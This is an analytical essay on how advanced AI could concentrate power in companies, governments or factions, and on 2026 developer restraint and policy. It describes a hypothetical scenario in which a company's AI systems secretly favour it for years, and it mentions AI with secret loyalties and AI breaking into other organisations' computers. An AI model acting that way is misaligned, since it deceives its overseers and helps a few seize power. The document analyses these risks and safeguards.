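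A government that seized the leading developer would have the best AI at first, but the model might be out of date within months if the engineers resigned. If AI did the research, the government wouldn't need the engineers. The automation that lets a developer pull ahead would therefore also make it more useful to seize. Courts could still block the takeover. Spreading data centres across several countries would make it harder for any one government to gain control of everything, but would also give each host government the chance to seize the data centres on its territory.

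Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for a government takeover because oligarchs shouldn't control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes this and notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings such demands. Nationalisation would take power away from a few wealthy people, but it would give AI to a government that already has police and an army. Whether power became more concentrated would depend on how much control the legislature and courts had over the officials in charge.

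A faction within the government could gain control even if the government as a whole didn't. The earliest sign might be a secret contract, or models available to the president's staff but not to members of Congress. Restrictions on what a developer may publish or sell would be a weaker sign, because governments also impose them for ordinary security reasons.

### Small advantages in many fields

80,000 Hours describes three processes that could concentrate power. A group could use AI to seize institutions, become so rich that institutions no longer matter, or interfere with people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. The profile's main worry is that these processes would reinforce one another. Control of a company or government brings money and influence over information. Money makes it easier to gain control of institutions, and people who are confused about what is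 happening are less likely to resist a takeover of institutions or a build-up of wealth. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which process matters most.

The profile includes an invented scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, but its rivals are only months behind. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032 AI companies provide most of the government's tax revenue. The president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival to form a company with 60 per cent of the computing behind American AI. He gives up when the council's AI predicts that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't need to.

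Apex never holds a majority on the council. The least plausible part of the scenario is that Apex's AI systems favour the company for years without anyone proving it, even though rivals have advanced AI of their own and strong reasons to investigate. This would be much more plausible if Apex merged with its main rival, so a merger between leading developers would be an important warning sign.

Suppose a group holds 20 per cent of all resources, and the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's grows by 10 per cent a year. Its share reaches 50 per cent after about 15 years and 80 per cent after about 29. It never rises by more than 2.4 percentage points in a year. Opponents would have good reason to act throughout, but no particular reason to act in one year rather than the next.

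*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a related process in which people can lose influence even if nobody plans it or seeks power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do so. 80,000 Hours notes that this overlaps with concentration of power but isn't the same, because AI systems could end up with the power instead of a few humans.

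Amodei thinks money and politics are already becoming too closely tied. AI data centres account for a substantial part of US economic growth, so the government has an interest in the success of the companies that build them. He connects this with technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and with the government's opposition to regulation.

An election, an independent press or a quarrel among the group's members could still interrupt the process. No single event would reveal the process, so an observer would have to track several statistics over many years, such as the share of taxes that comes from AI companies and the number of separate suppliers whose AI advises the government.

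### When power stays dispersed

None of this has to happen. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI's ability to persuade people or do research might level off, or that regulators might adapt in time. People who want to seize power might also hesitate because they don't trust the AI to obey them.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei said that American developers were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If these gaps hold steady or shrink as AI does more of the research, that will be good evidence against a single winner, but not against concentration in a small group.

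Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, fears that concentration could be the "default path", as he writes on his blog, Windows on Theory. The few who can afford ever larger systems might capture all the value these systems produce. But he doesn't think the technology determines who controls it. In the 1960s many people on the left saw computers as part of the military-industrial complex, but in the 1970s hobbyists who wanted computers to liberate people helped start the personal computer industry. Computers were shrinking then, while AI systems are growing, so people who want to disperse control of AI may have to rely more on law and politics than the hobbyists did.

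Power can also be concentrated within states even when it is balanced between them. Amodei imagines several countries that each have AI strong enough to defend against the others and use it to repress their own populations, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Who restrained whom in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before letting a newly trained model do research on its successors.

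These decisions show that developers can restrain themselves when they want to. The six-week delay wasn't a very severe test, since it was much shorter than the usual lead over Chinese models. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though a one-day rise can have many causes. Some pauses may also widen a lead. Anthropic also held back new advanced models from general release. If a developer keeps a model from its customers for six months but starts using it for its own research after two weeks, it has several months of use before anyone else gets the model.

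The US government did little to restrain the largest AI companies. In late September, their executives signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the agreement recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The agreement shows what the president wanted, but the government could have demanded much more.

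Other authorities may put more pressure on AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The US Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating AI developers. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A fine of 3 per cent wouldn't deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy, but an order to shut down might, if officials could enforce it.

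American voters have found it hard to turn their opinions into law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In the November elections the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Without those votes, Congress can still hold hearings, or attach AI rules to spending bills that a president can't easily veto.

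Another difficulty is that political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

Governments also depend on developers for information. METR could examine Anthropic only because the company invited it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. Both are reasonable concerns, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is needed for safety.

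So far developers have mostly restrained themselves, and governments have hardly tried to restrain them. The year's events therefore provide little evidence about whether a state could stop a developer that refused to cooperate, or whether anyone could stop a state that had taken over a developer.

### Guarding AI or dividing it

If AI is a dominant resource, policy should focus on who gets it. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants democracies to stop selling them to China. He estimates that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expects those years to be decisive. Ending these sales would limit China's relative position as well as its absolute capability, so it could prevent Chinese dominance while making American dominance more likely.

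If several resources matter, it is more useful to keep several holders of each and to make it harder to convert one resource into another. 80,000 Hours and MacAskill and Moorhouse all propose spreading data centres across more democracies. 80,000 Hours also suggests writing contracts between developers and governments so that neither gains too much influence. Where wide access to the best AI would be dangerous, Congress and independent auditors could still have access, so that the executive branch wouldn't be the only part of government with advanced AI. Amodei suggests that developers publicly promise not to stockpile military equipment or use their products for propaganda. If someone could check that the companies kept these promises, they would make it harder to turn AI into armed force or public support.

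The two approaches conflict when guarding AI means concentrating it in a single project. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies AI's long-term effects, objects that a project strong enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would also be strong enough to rule it. He compares it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which tempts even people who want to use it for good. Ordinary people behave well partly because they depend on others who can object or stop cooperating. The leaders of an all-powerful project would lose that restraint, and the project would attract people who wanted power. Even if its leaders governed kindly, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

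Cotton-Barratt deliberately gives only one side of the case, and accepts that a single project might still be the best available option. Competing developers may neglect safety to stay ahead, and having more developers creates more chances for someone to misuse a dangerous model. He thinks even a few separate projects would remove much of the danger of a single one, if they didn't collude. A single project could also let many companies adapt and sell its models, but whoever issued the licences would still control them all.

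Barak argues that training AI to behave well is no substitute for democratic control. He thinks developers have to build the distribution of power into AI systems from the start, because centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. That possibility is a serious problem for anyone who wants one trusted project to develop AI safely and share the power later, because by then nobody else might be able to make the project keep its promise.

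Checks on one actor can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for an insider to give a model secret loyalties, but it also slows copying, which helps the leading company stay ahead. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, the benefit will probably outweigh the drawback, but it gives no estimate.

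Some measures would help whether power comes from one dominant resource or from several. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders test it for secret loyalties, and governments could protect employees who report abuses. But 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may remove such safeguards once they become inconvenient.
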